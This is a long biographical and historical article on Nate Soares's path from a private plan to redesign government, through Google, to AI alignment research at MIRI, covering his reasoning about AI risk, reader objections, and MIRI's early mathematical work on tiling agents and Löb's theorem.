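# Nate Soares's move from Google to AI alignment research at MIRI

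## The plan Soares gave up: redesigning government

Nate Soares is a former Google software engineer who went to work on the risk from advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Before that, he spent about nine years on a private plan to redesign government. By July 2013 he had come to think AI was the more pressing problem, and he put the plan aside. He became a full-time researcher at MIRI in April 2014 and its executive director in June 2015.

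### MIRI, LessWrong and the Sequences

MIRI works on the danger from AI smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013.

MIRI's work was based on the ideas of an intelligence explosion and existential risk. In an intelligence explosion, an AI able to improve AI design could rapidly improve itself to far beyond human ability. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. MIRI's staff feared that an intelligence explosion could lead to either outcome if the resulting AI pursued the wrong goals. They proposed building "Friendly AI", which *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) described as a stably self-improving AI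 with humane values. Researchers now mostly speak of AI alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend.

LessWrong is a web forum on reasoning and AI, where Soares posts as So8res. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began in November 2006. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with his posts from that blog. The site's *History of Less Wrong* dates its peak activity to 2011 to 2013, when Soares came across it.

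Those posts by Yudkowsky are the Sequences, a series of essays from 2006 to 2009. Most are not about AI. The Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* index lists hundreds of titles on evidence, self-deception, evolution, the meaning of words, quantum physics and ethics.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained this detour in the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. In MIRI's early years, Yudkowsky had argued for AI safety research directly. The people who turned up were interested in future technology, but their replies to even the basic arguments resembled free association. So Yudkowsky wrote instead for people who wanted to reason better, hoping they would be able to handle the argument about AI when they got to it. LessWrong's users call the obstacle he faced an inferential gap, meaning the number of unfamiliar steps a listener must accept before a conclusion makes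 sense.

This seems to have worked as a way of finding helpers. Muehlhauser typically asked people who had just begun to donate or do research how they first came across MIRI or its circle. The Sequences were the second most common answer, after Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, so Soares's route was a common one. The tally was informal and covered only people who had already decided to help, so it doesn't show how many readers were not persuaded.

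### MIRI's turn to mathematics

In 2013 MIRI was changing from an outreach organization into a research institute. Its best-known activity had been the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and MIRI agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on January 30, 2013, and mentioned that it also suited a growing emphasis on technical research.

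In the strategy post that followed on April 13, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research toward the mathematics of Friendly AI. Its staff doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun doing the same work with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into "philosophy problems", which are still too confusing to state precisely, and "math problems", which can be stated precisely. How to work out what humans value, beyond what they say they want, is a philosophy problem. The Löbian obstacle is a math problem. Suppose that an AI, before rewriting its own program, tries to prove that the new version will reason soundly. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that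 relies on such a system therefore cannot fully verify the reasoning of a successor that relies on the same one.

MIRI's staff preferred problems of this sort for practical reasons. Good philosophical and strategic research was hard to buy because few people could do it, but a mathematician can take up a well-stated problem without sharing MIRI's views on AI. As an example, they cited a draft result on MIRI's blog that Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented on within hours.

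The institute that made this turn had five full-time employees at the end of 2013, and only one of them, Yudkowsky, was a researcher, according to the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. It held five workshops that year for 35 outside and associated researchers, partly to make progress on the problems and partly to find people to hire. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports contributions of $1,237,557 for 2014, slightly less than in 2013, when one exceptional donation had brought in about $525,000. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued the shift toward less outreach and more technical research. In these years a newcomer could help most by learning mathematics, the subject Soares had turned down as a teenager.

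### The sources and their dates

Almost everything on record about Soares's earlier plan comes from Soares, and nearly all of that from one essay, *On saving the world*, dated January 30, 2014 in the LessWrong archive. It is the last of five posts on productivity. The first, *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, covers what Soares had achieved in the preceding months, the next three describe his methods, and the fifth explains his motives. Soares later copied all five to his blog, Minding Our Way, with a note on each that it came from LessWrong. The LessWrong dates are the original ones.

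Soares was still at Google when the essay appeared, and he mentions the job in the present tense. He had made up his mind about AI half a year earlier and would not start at MIRI until April. The essay is therefore evidence about why he changed his mind, but it doesn't explain why he resigned.

The account is also retrospective. In the first post of the series, Soares says the plan began "a decade ago", when he was fourteen, which makes it about 2004. He was writing with the outcome known, on a forum that Yudkowsky had founded, and partly to answer people who had asked how he came to share MIRI's aims. Stories told in those circumstances tend to be tidier than the events. Soares acknowledges that he left out much of his doubt, along with a year in which he dismissed the whole idea before returning to it. In a comment under *On saving the world*, he added that he had tried to present each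 earlier view as he held it at the time, that he did not necessarily still endorse those views, and that the Nate of 2005 was "far too arrogant".

Few people could check Soares's story, because he told only a handful about the plan and pursued it alongside an otherwise ordinary life. He expected the essay to surprise most of his friends. MIRI mentions him in its research review for 2013, but only in connection with the mathematics he learned that year.

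### From testing reforms to an ideal system

The plan began at the end of ninth grade, when Soares learned how the U.S. government works. He had been programming for about a year and a half and had come to believe that a good design is small and leaves no room for arbitrary choices. By that standard, the American system looked to him clumsy and full of loopholes, though he had previously assumed that very clever people had designed it with great care.

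He could think of a dozen improvements, but he assumed they would have bad effects that he, as a ninth-grader, had not foreseen. So the first item on his list was a system of government that made it easy to test many reforms in parallel and had a process for adopting the ones that proved to work.

Soares thought nothing of the kind existed. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that state governments were supposed to serve this purpose, but didn't know whether they ever had. The reader had a point, since American states pass different laws and copy one another. But the copying is voluntary, and a reform can succeed in one state for decades without spreading, so the second half of the proposal is still missing.

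This was when Soares decided to "save the world". He says he never believed he would manage it and expected to struggle for decades to little effect.

In 2005 a teacher introduced Soares to *Ishmael*, a philosophical novel by Daniel Quinn. He came to disagree with most of its ideas, but it made him more ambitious. He now wanted to design a replacement for the existing government rather than improve it, and for that he had to know what sort of society he was aiming for. He did not expect to implement the design himself. He thought reformers could push governments more easily if they had a written ideal to push them toward, and he had in mind the *Communist Manifesto*, which had changed the world.

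Soares accepted two obvious objections to his project, that no one system suits everybody and that no one person is wise enough to design it. He therefore aimed for what he calls a meta-structure, a system that starts out imperfect and "ratchets towards perfection". The parallel testing of reforms looks like an early version of this idea. He also required the system to work for people who are greedy and apathetic, since he thought it was easy to design a utopia for people who are neither.

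Soares had no way to test his ideas. Several times he settled on one, considered it perfect for a few months and then found a fatal flaw. Eventually he noticed that he had usually glimpsed the flaw early on and explained it away. He regards the habit of catching such doubts sooner as the start of his training in rationality. This habit was still a poor substitute for experiments, which was a serious weakness in a plan that depended on testing reforms.

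### College, start-ups and Google

Soares explicitly decided against studying mathematics because he thought changing governments would take charisma, political connections and knowledge of how the major governments work. He went to college in Washington, D.C., to study political science. His second major was computer science, which he loved and could earn a living from. He found that political science was about politicians. In a required introductory course, he realized that he had wanted to learn economics, and he switched from political science.

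The formal training refined his ideas, but he had trouble explaining them. He had hoped for criticism, but by his account nobody found a flaw in the reasoning because almost nobody followed it that far. Listeners got stuck three or four steps before the interesting part, often because they didn't know basic economics or game theory. Others heard an attack on their own political side. He concluded that there was an inferential gap between him and his listeners, and he became wary of sharing the ideas at all.

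That may be what happened, but his account doesn't rule out that listeners balked because his conclusion was wrong, even if they couldn't say where. A person who takes resistance as a sign of missing background, and then speaks only to people who have that background, will also hear fewer objections. Soares did have a few friends who knew enough economics to find faults in his reasoning, and he valued them for it, but the essay gives no example of the faults they found.

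By the time he graduated, he considered the design finished. He had also tried three technology start-ups. Two failed. The third was healthier, but he and his partners closed it because they expected to earn less from it than from salaried jobs in the industry. The programming experience helped him get the job at Google.

Soares does not describe the design in the essay. He says that nature forces it at every step, that it needs no arbitrary choices, and that it moves toward the best arrangement over time. He does not explain who would choose the reforms to be tested, how anyone would measure success, or what would stop the people in power from blocking a result they disliked. He again cites inferential distance as his reason for withholding the design, and adds that he may write it up one day, which readers asked him to do. Nobody can tell from the essay whether the design was any good,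 or how much was lost when Soares turned to something else.

### The book and the website

Once Soares had settled on his ideas, he began trying to persuade people of them after work. He thought stating his conclusions outright would fail, so he took two indirect approaches.

One was a book, which Soares never finished, of simple, cheap changes to the present system of government that might have large benefits. He wanted to draw readers away from treating every political question as a contest between two teams, a habit LessWrong's users call blue-green thinking, after the rival chariot-racing factions of Byzantium. Once readers were used to altering the system in small ways, they would be ready for later books with more radical proposals.

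The other was a website, simplifience. Soares wanted it to teach people to grasp the idea behind an explanation and discard the historical clutter around it, a habit he thought he had had since childhood. He hoped people with that habit would be able to cross the inferential gap between his thinking and theirs. He never felt ready to publicize the site, and in the essay he describes it as an unfinished jumble of rationality training, mathematics and enthusiasm for science.

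Like the Sequences, Simplifience was meant to teach people to think more clearly so that they could later follow an unfamiliar argument. Soares did not know about this similarity when he started. While doing research for the site, he kept finding LessWrong articles that made his points better than he had, and his pages grew increasingly like them. He did not read the Sequences through for some time, and it did not occur to him that their author might have an agenda as large as his own.

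### Two beliefs that outlasted the plan

Soares brought two convictions with him from the years of political work, and his later argument about AI depends on both.

The first is that society neglects its largest problems even when they are plain to see, which Soares and Yudkowsky call civilizational inadequacy. Soares traces this belief to his childhood discovery that churchgoers did not act on what they professed, and then to the lesson about government, after which he saw disease and injustice as products of neglect. Yudkowsky applied the same idea to AI. According to Open Philanthropy's record of an October 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy, he said that civilization did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

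Someone who trusts governments and universities to notice a danger in time can accept that AI is dangerous and still leave the problem to them. Soares did not trust them, and had not for years before he read anything about AI. His evidence, a badly designed legislature and a lukewarm congregation, shows that institutions can fail, but it is weak grounds for expecting them to fail on a particular technical problem that few people had yet looked at.

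The second conviction is that somebody must attempt what will probably fail. Soares reasons that if everyone gives up because success is so unlikely, then the rare person who could have succeeded never tries. If one person's chance of saving the world is one in a million, he writes, "there had better be a million people trying". A reader worked out the sum. If a million people each have an independent chance of one in a million, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

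1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63.2%.

The reader added that the chances cannot really be independent. A million people who all make the same mistake are not much more likely to succeed than one. The argument also assumes that a failed attempt does little harm, which is more plausible for an unfinished book than for a new form of government.

Together, the two convictions are reasons to work on a large problem that others are neglecting, even at long odds, but they aren't reasons to choose government in particular. By his own account, Soares went nearly a decade without asking himself whether better social systems were the right problem to work on.

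## How Soares came to rank AI risk first, by July 2013

Soares found the Sequences while doing research for simplifience, his website on clear thinking. At first he read only the essays on ideas he already had. Then he decided to read the rest, because he thought he could learn to think better from someone with similar insights. In the first post of his productivity series, from January 2014, he says he read them all about a year earlier. In *On saving the world* he says that he then spent many months reconsidering and agreed with MIRI's conclusions by July 2013. If both dates are right, he took about half a year to change his mind.

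Yudkowsky's writing style caught Soares's attention before the argument did. Soares recognized the long explanations, the detours into subjects that seemed irrelevant, and the readers who got stuck two or three steps before the interesting part, because he had run into the same trouble when he tried to explain his plan for government. He says this familiar pattern made him pay attention "above all else". It was a good reason to keep reading but no evidence for the conclusion, since a writer who is wrong may also need long explanations to persuade readers.

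When Soares understood the idea of an intelligence explosion, it felt like having ten years' worth of wind knocked out of him. He says the danger from AI shook him less than realizing that he had never asked whether social reform was the best use of his effort, and that existential risk had not crossed his mind. If he could miss that, he could have missed other things too, so he did not simply replace one cause with the other.

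### The argument in four premises

Soares states his argument in one short paragraph of the essay. It has four premises:

1. Society handles large problems badly.
2. Little can hold back a strong intelligence.
3. An AI will not find good values by itself.
4. The stakes are higher than those of bad government.

From these he concludes that AI is a more pressing problem than the one he had been working on.

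Soares was already convinced that society handles large problems badly, mainly because of what he had learned about the U.S. government. Some commenters thought he was too hard on the government. One pointed out that the framers of the Constitution had studied the loopholes in earlier systems. For example, England had "rotten boroughs", districts that kept their seat in Parliament with hardly any residents, so the framers required a census every ten years. Another commenter preferred to work on small things and trust society to get by as it always had, but admitted that the changes of recent decades might make this less safe.

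Soares later gave evidence about AI itself, when he took questions in June 2015 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good with one's time and money. He said that billions of dollars a year were going into making AI more capable. MIRI's research team had three people, and he named only two researchers elsewhere who were working directly on the technical problems of making AI safe. This evidence is a better reason to expect AI safety to be neglected than a badly designed legislature is, though it dates from two years after he changed his mind.

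He had also "long since concluded" that little can hold back a strong intelligence. The essay contains no argument for this, only a childhood memory that is very weak evidence about machines. At twelve or thirteen, he decided that anyone really smart should be able to get out of any mess, including being typecast at school as the smart kid.

The Sequences gave the intelligence explosion as a reason to expect an intelligence much stronger than a human one. In a commenter's summary, each improvement speeds up the next, and even if the process has a limit, the AI that reaches it will be extremely powerful. In 2015 a questioner asked Soares whether self-improvement might bring only small gains near the human level. He thought this unlikely. He expected that he would become superintelligent "pretty quickly" himself if he had a readable copy of his own source code, money to speed up his thinking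 and the ability to run many copies of himself. He said a shortage of hardware could prevent this, but he didn't think hardware was the bottleneck.

Soares did change his mind about the values an AI would have. He had vaguely assumed that an AI would seek out good values, and he says he gave this up easily because he was a moral relativist. If no moral truths hold for every possible mind, an AI cannot discover them, however clever it is. The same commenter's summary of the Sequences includes two further steps that relativism alone does not establish. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's effectiveness does not determine its goals. The second is that human values are a tiny part of the range of possible goals, so a small error in specifying them could be catastrophic. The essay offers no proof of the orthogonality thesis, and another commenter asked Soares whether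 he had one or just found the thesis intuitive.

Soares also learned from the Sequences what was at stake. Bad government causes a great deal of suffering and death, but people can reform it later, which they couldn't do after human extinction.

Besides the four premises, the argument requires that somebody will eventually build such an AI and that research done beforehand can make it safer. Soares took both for granted in the essay. Most of the serious objections concern the second.

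### How Soares checked the argument

Soares then dropped his line of thought completely after finding a basic flaw in it, which LessWrong users call "halt, melt, and catch fire". He tried to return to a neutral position and work out from the beginning how to save the world. He knew that learning about AI risk from Yudkowsky had biased him toward Yudkowsky's view. He also did not want to seize on the second big problem he came across merely because it was bigger than the first.

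He lists three errors he tried to avoid. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which a story seems more likely as vivid details are added, though each one makes it less probable. Another is relying too much on the inside view, which means judging a case by its own details and ignoring how similar cases turned out. The last is Pascal's mugging, an argument in which the promised payoff is so large that it seems to justify acting on a tiny probability.

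These are sensible precautions, but readers can't tell how well he applied them. Soares says that he "read a lot" and "weighed the evidence", but not what he read or which evidence counted most. He doesn't name the other risks he compared with AI, or anything that would have changed his answer. He also doesn't list which of MIRI's conclusions he came to share, and someone could agree with MIRI that AI is the most important problem but doubt that mathematics is the way to solve it. He ended up agreeing with Yudkowsky, the author he was trying not to favor, as one would expect either if Yudkowsky was right or if the precautions had failed.

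A commenter tested his caution about huge stakes by objecting to his statement that we hold "the entire future of the universe in our hands". The commenter replied that this was too much justification, and that any argument was suspect if it implied that you are one of the few beings, out of perhaps 10^80, on whom everything depends. The commenter thought it more reasonable to suppose that something unknown prevents civilizations from spreading through the universe.

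Another commenter answered that ordinary evidence can easily overcome odds of 1 in 10^80. Anyone who flips a coin 266 times gets a sequence with about that probability and has no trouble believing it. The first commenter objected that some sequence had to come up, so an ordinary one is no surprise. In their view, living at the dawn of an intergalactic civilization is more like getting 266 heads in a row, which would make most people suspect the coin.

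The objection is a good one against the line about the universe. It weakens the case for working on AI much less, because the death of everyone on Earth would already be worse than bad government. Whether that case is a Pascal's mugging depends on how likely everyone is to die and how much research can reduce the risk, and Soares gives no figure for either.

### Timescales and coordination

One commenter thought the choice between government and AI must depend on timing. If most existential risk is far away, the commenter argued, helping society coordinate and make decisions would probably reduce it more than working on the risks directly. Soares agreed that timing matters, and wrote that he would have kept working on coordination if he expected AI to take millennia. But he thought AI was decades to centuries away, and that replacing the present system of governments and nations would take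 about as long even if all went well.

Soares's argument therefore required only that AI not arrive long after a reform of government could be completed. It did not depend on AI being close, and his 2015 forecast was also very wide. The commenter's summary of the Sequences, by contrast, ends with the claim that AI is coming "pretty soon".

His second reason was that a fully friendly AI would also solve society's coordination problems, so building one was the better goal whether or not his ideas about government were sound.

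The commenter had also asked when the balance tipped. Soares took this to mean the date when an hour of work on AI became more valuable than an hour spent reorganizing people. He found the question strange but guessed 1850, since starting then would have left people ready to build a friendly AI as soon as they could build a computer.

The commenter was suspicious of any date before about 1965 and was not sure that the balance had tipped even by 2014. They made three points in reply:

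- The argument about coordination works in both directions. A friendly AI would help society to coordinate, but a society that coordinates well is also more likely to build AI safely.
- Very early work is hard to aim at safety. It might just bring AI sooner, although a researcher could perhaps separate out a part such as how to give an AI the right values.
- Society seems to be getting better at coordination over the long run. Work that brings AI sooner might therefore do harm, because a less capable society would have to deal with it. The commenter did see some advantage in early AI, which would have less computing power, but thought this mattered less.

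Someone else noted that nobody could have worked on AI in 1850, before modern set theory existed, unless work on mathematical logic in general counts. Soares did not answer these points in the thread, and the one about coordination is hard to dismiss. If each goal helps with the other, which to work on first depends on where people can make progress, even though friendly AI would fix coordination.

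Soares dealt with this more directly in his replies to other readers. One argued that even if the danger from AI was fifty years off, better government would do good in the meantime, and that learning to make governments serve their citizens' values might help with making programs serve their programmers' values. Soares said he had "really wanted" to find that he should stay with reform, but he had no powerful friends or political influence, and most of the skills he had developed would be just as useful for AI. Another reader suggested that government might be the best way to make AI safe. Soares accepted that it might, but his own plan would have required a few million people to leave their nations, and he didn't expect to persuade them.

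These replies are stronger than the argument that friendly AI would solve everything, but they are partly about Soares himself, and someone with political connections could accept them and still choose reform. One commenter, who had begun contributing to MIRI more than ten years earlier and still considered its work of paramount importance, had recently turned to designing political systems. Their reasons included personal circumstances and not wanting to commit everything to one approach.

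By June 2015 Soares was giving coordination more weight. He saw only two ways for things to go well: an AI with the right goals that could stop dangerous ones from taking off, or a very large amount of global coordination. He thought the first looked "slightly more promising". When asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, he named policy work and international coordination, because an arms race would make it much harder to ensure that anyone built a safe AI.

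### Wildeford's objection to unproven causes

A reader could accept all of Soares's reasoning so far and still doubt that anyone can do useful work on such a distant danger. Peter Wildeford, a donor in the effective altruism movement who then used the surname Hurford, made this case in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)* (Wildeford, 2013). He published it on August 7, just after Soares had made up his mind. Wildeford agreed that the far future matters most and that people can influence it, but he doubted that they can do so reliably, and MIRI was one of his examples.

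Wildeford's main evidence was that common sense has a poor record in charity. The Even Start Family Literacy Program had no effect on literacy, even though teaching parents and children to read together sounds certain to help. A widely used estimate held that treating people for intestinal worms bought a year of healthy life for $3.41. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, found five errors in the calculation, and the corrected figure was $326.43. Wildeford argued that if people make mistakes this large about programs they can observe, their estimates for the far future deserve even less trust.

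He also pointed out that a plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to work, succeeds only about 35% of the time. He compared giving to such causes with paying $2 for a chance to win $100 without knowing the odds. If all you know is that the chance lies between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10, the ticket is worth between 67 cents and $10, so you can't tell whether it is worth $2. After a period of indecision, Wildeford decided to resume giving to GiveWell's top charities, except where a donation would help him learn which causes work.

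In June 2015, a questioner raised this essay with Soares, who denied that AI safety was speculative. He asked readers to imagine proposing research on nuclear containment in 1942, when physicists on the Manhattan Project were already working out how to build a bomb. He thought nobody would call that proposal speculative, and that AI was in a similar position because so many people were trying to build it. Anyone who disagreed would have to argue that AI will never work or that it will be safe by default, and he found both arguments flimsy.

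The analogy is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, but a less convincing one to Wildeford, who doubted that people can tell which work will help. Physicists in 1942 understood the chain reaction they wanted to contain, whereas nobody in 2013 knew what an AI smarter than humans would look like inside.

Soares had three replies to the doubt about usefulness. One was that Wildeford was comparing MIRI with the wrong things. He argued that people are bad at deliberate social change but have a good record of putting new fields on a mathematical footing, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing did for computing, Claude Shannon for information theory, and Andrey Kolmogorov, in part, for probability. This also counts against Soares's old plan, which relied on deliberate social change. But his examples are all successes, and Wildeford's essay had already warned about such lists, because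 people hear about the attempts that worked and forget the rest. Soares said he would welcome an attempt to measure the difference between the two kinds of effort.

Soares agreed that any one team was unlikely to solve the problem, but took this as a reason to fund more teams. He also rejected the claim that MIRI's work gets no feedback, since a proof shows clearly whether an idea works. He wrote that feedback doesn't get much more concrete than "your idea provably doesn't work". For example, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had proposed a formal definition of an AI that would be indifferent to certain outcomes, and a colleague then showed that such an AI would give in to blackmail.

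That is real feedback on the mathematics, but it can't show whether the people who eventually build advanced AI will need the results. Soares accepted that critics could reasonably question this. To weigh AI safety against saving children from malaria, he relied on a rough calculation of his own, the kind of estimate that Wildeford's essay warned against trusting. The calculation favored AI, but he did not publish it with his answer.

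In the discussion under Soares's answer, forum user John Maxwell pointed out that the smallpox vaccine was an unproven cause, being the first vaccine ever, yet it saved hundreds of millions of lives. Wildeford replied that he regretted the word "unproven". He had meant to recommend work that gets quick feedback and proceeds by experiment, which he thought described MIRI in some ways but not in others. The vaccine fits that description well, since Edward Jenner could inoculate people and see whether they caught smallpox. Wildeford later moved closer to Soares's position. By 2024, as a reader noted under the original essay, he was running IAPS, a think tank on AI policy.

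### A million people trying

Soares's remark about a million people trying applies to AI risk as much as to government. If each person has an independent one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. It falls short of 100% because two or more people succeed in some cases, which leaves others where nobody does.

The reader who calculated this figure also worked out how many people it would take to reach a given probability of success, P:

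n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶)

A 99% chance would take about 4.6 million people, and a 99.99% chance about 9.2 million. Each newcomer adds less than the one before. The first person adds a one-in-a-million chance, but someone who joins after a million others adds only about 37% of that. The line is therefore a better argument for joining a nearly empty field, as AI safety was in 2013, than for joining a crowded one.

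In practice the attempts are not independent, because people working on the same problem read the same books and rely on the same assumptions. Suppose all million people share one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and nobody can succeed if it is false. If each person's overall chance is still one in a million, it must be two in a million when the assumption is true. The chance that somebody succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000), or about 43%, and adding more people cannot raise it above 50%. If the assumption has only a 1% chance of being true, the limit is 1%.

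People who came to AI risk through the Sequences shared many assumptions, so adding more such people would help less than the formula implies. A team with a different approach would help more. In 2015 Soares was considering a second team at MIRI with a different approach, once the first was growing steadily.

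## From Google engineer to director of MIRI, August 2013 to June 2015

After Soares decided that AI was the more pressing problem, he donated part of his Google salary to MIRI and, on August 11, 2013, began studying the mathematics its researchers used.

### Four months of textbooks

Soares had degrees in computer science and economics but had taken only two mathematics courses in college. MIRI published a list of courses and textbooks for people who wanted to do its kind of research, and he worked from it until December 12, two days before a MIRI workshop. According to his productivity series, he studied seven textbooks and finished five. He usually studied 30 to 40 hours a week alongside his job, though only 5 to 15 in November, and he put the total at slightly under 500 hours.

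Soares's figures are consistent. Of the nearly 18 weeks, November accounts for about 20 to 65 hours and the other 13.4 weeks for about 400 to 540, so the total should be roughly 420 to 600. A total just under 500 implies an average of about 34 hours a week outside November. This checks only the arithmetic, because all the figures come from Soares. But when MIRI announced his hiring, it confirmed that he had worked through much of the list in time for the workshop (MIRI, 2014).

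American colleges usually expect about 45 hours of work per credit, so 500 hours is worth about 11 credits, a little less than one full-time semester. Doing this alongside a full-time job was unusual. With a 40-hour week at Google, he would have been working 70 to 80 hours in a typical week, and he reported that his job suffered somewhat.

Soares also wrote about what he was learning. In *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, he explained a paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff to LessWrong's readers and listed its typos. He suggested a change to one of the paper's constructions, then added an update explaining why the change fails.

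### Why an AI cannot simply trust its copy

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is about "tiling" agents, each of which builds a slightly better version of itself that then does the same. The parent has to be confident in its successor without predicting each of its actions, because a successor it could fully predict would hardly be smarter than the parent.

This is where the Löbian obstacle comes in. Each agent in the paper reasons in a formal system, T, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It can prove that a successor built the same way will also act only on such proofs. To conclude that the successor's actions really will be safe, it needs a general principle, for every statement S:

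If T proves S, then S is true.

According to Löb's theorem, if T proves this principle for some statement S, then T also proves S itself. A system that proved it for every statement would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so its proofs would be worthless.

One way around the theorem is to give each successor a weaker system. Adding to T the axiom that T is consistent produces a stronger system, T+1. Repeating the step produces T+2, which can prove that T+1 is consistent. But an agent that starts with T+100 loses some mathematical power with every generation and has no levels left after a hundred. Soares explains in the walkthrough that starting from an infinitely high level does not help, because any descending chain still ends after finitely many steps.

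Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of systems in which each one proves that whatever the next one proves is true. The systems are consistent but unsound, meaning they prove some false statements. One version proves that the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. Soares called the result a technical victory but did not think a real agent should reason this way.

### The December 2013 workshop and "Fallenstein's Monster"

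MIRI invited Soares to the first two days of its next workshop, with the possibility of staying longer, and he treated the visit as a trial. The workshop ran from December 14 to 20 in Berkeley. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 13 participants, most from universities such as Harvard, Princeton and Stanford. Soares is one of two listed under Google.

The participants wrote up their results during the workshop and in the days just after, because even drafts from earlier workshops had taken a long time. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Soares as the author of one report, "Fallenstein's Monster", which is named after Benja Fallenstein, then a researcher at the University of Bristol. Fallenstein describes the result and the difficulty behind it in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013).

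But any sequence like Herreshoff's must be unsound, because of what MIRI's researchers call the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, a line of agents, each using the next system in the sequence, all want a certain button to be pressed at some time. Each agent presses the button only if it cannot prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or find a proof that it will be pressed later. Since the first agent trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed, and all of them have proved something false.

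The workshop's solution was to have the agents trust their successors less. In the new sequence, each system proves only that the next one is consistent, and all the systems are sound. An agent can still trust its successor about statements of the form "P(x) holds for every x", where a computer can check P(x) for any particular x. If such a statement were false, a calculation would reveal a counterexample, and a successor that had proved the statement could also prove the counterexample, so its system would be inconsistent. The goal "the world is not destroyed before time n" can take this form, but "someone eventually presses the button" cannot, because no amount of waiting would refute it.

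For goals that don't obviously fit this form, the researchers added an earlier idea of Fallenstein's called parametric polymorphism. The agent's goal becomes keeping the world safe for κ steps, where κ is a number whose size the agent doesn't know. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1. The agent can't tell when its trust in successors will run out, but a mathematician outside the system can show that κ may be as large as anyone likes.

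"Fallenstein's Monster" combines the two techniques, and Fallenstein explained that it got the name because it looks "rather grafted together". In a later comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, Soares wrote that the original technique requires goals that can be divided into separate time steps. He said the more powerful version can also handle a goal such as doing something eventually, where the agent has a while before it must set a deadline.

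It is hard to say how much of this was Soares's work. Fallenstein credits him with the write-up. MIRI listed the monster among Fallenstein's contributions when it hired them both, and said Soares had shown he could contribute "in a variety of ways, including writing". The workshop was therefore good evidence that after four months of study he could follow and explain MIRI's newest mathematics, but weaker evidence that he could produce such results alone.

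The result was also far from any practical AI. Fallenstein hoped to find a prettier solution and acknowledged that a realistic AI would have to use probability to reason about the physical world.

### Donating or working

In January 2014 Soares was an unpaid outside collaborator at MIRI, with the title of research associate, and he intended to stay at Google. When a reader asked why he didn't work for MIRI instead, he answered that Google paid him and that he gave MIRI a fair portion of his salary. He said he had not been doing research long enough to be confident that it was worth more than his donations, and he also needed money to live on. MIRI could support few full-time researchers, and he did not think he should be near the top of its list.

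This was a reasonable case for earning to give, which means keeping a well-paid job in order to donate. Soares had just spent a week among people with far more mathematical training, and his money could help pay one of them.

MIRI announced on March 13 that it had hired Soares and Fallenstein. In a talk to supporters, Muehlhauser introduced them as full-time Friendly AI researchers and told the audience to mark March 2014 as the month when MIRI started building its Friendly AI team. Soares started on April 1, well after the announcement, so he must have changed his mind within about ten weeks.

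Neither Soares nor MIRI seems to have said publicly what changed. The job offer answered one of his doubts, because MIRI evidently wanted him and could pay him, but it did not settle whether his research was worth more than his donations. By March he and Fallenstein were writing several papers together, and one guess is that this made him more confident. Another is that he trusted MIRI's judgment of his ability over his own.

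MIRI's needs may also have mattered. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2014) was still advertising for a mathematical researcher, at competitive pay. An organization that has the money for a post but nobody to fill it gains more from a suitable researcher than from another donation. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2015, Soares said that MIRI was then short of talent, but would probably be short of money again by the end of the year if it hired as planned.

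He did not turn against earning to give. In the same session he estimated that ten people giving as much as MIRI's most committed individual donors would together match the annual giving of the Thiel Foundation, one of MIRI's large funders. He thought people tended to overestimate how many such donors MIRI had.

In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) told MIRI's supporters that he attended his first workshop while still at Google and "was offered a job soon after". That is accurate, but it leaves out the weeks when he was an unpaid associate and expected to remain a donor. MIRI's list of workshops still gives his affiliation as Google in May 2014, but the entry is probably out of date, since his other biographies say he started in April.

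### The first year's papers

Soares's early work at MIRI continued the research from the workshop. He and Fallenstein had shown that certain agents that reason by proof can approve successors like themselves, provided they can prove some basic facts about their environment. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), Soares applied this result to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. He showed that graphs with a particular structure meet the requirements, and he simplified the conditions under which the agents can build successors.

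The largest project of the year was MIRI's technical agenda, a set of papers on the problems it thought researchers should solve before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans. Soares and Fallenstein wrote the overview, according to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*. MIRI compiled the agenda for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico organized by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The conference led to an open letter on AI, and Soares noted that the accompanying list of research priorities cited the agenda extensively.

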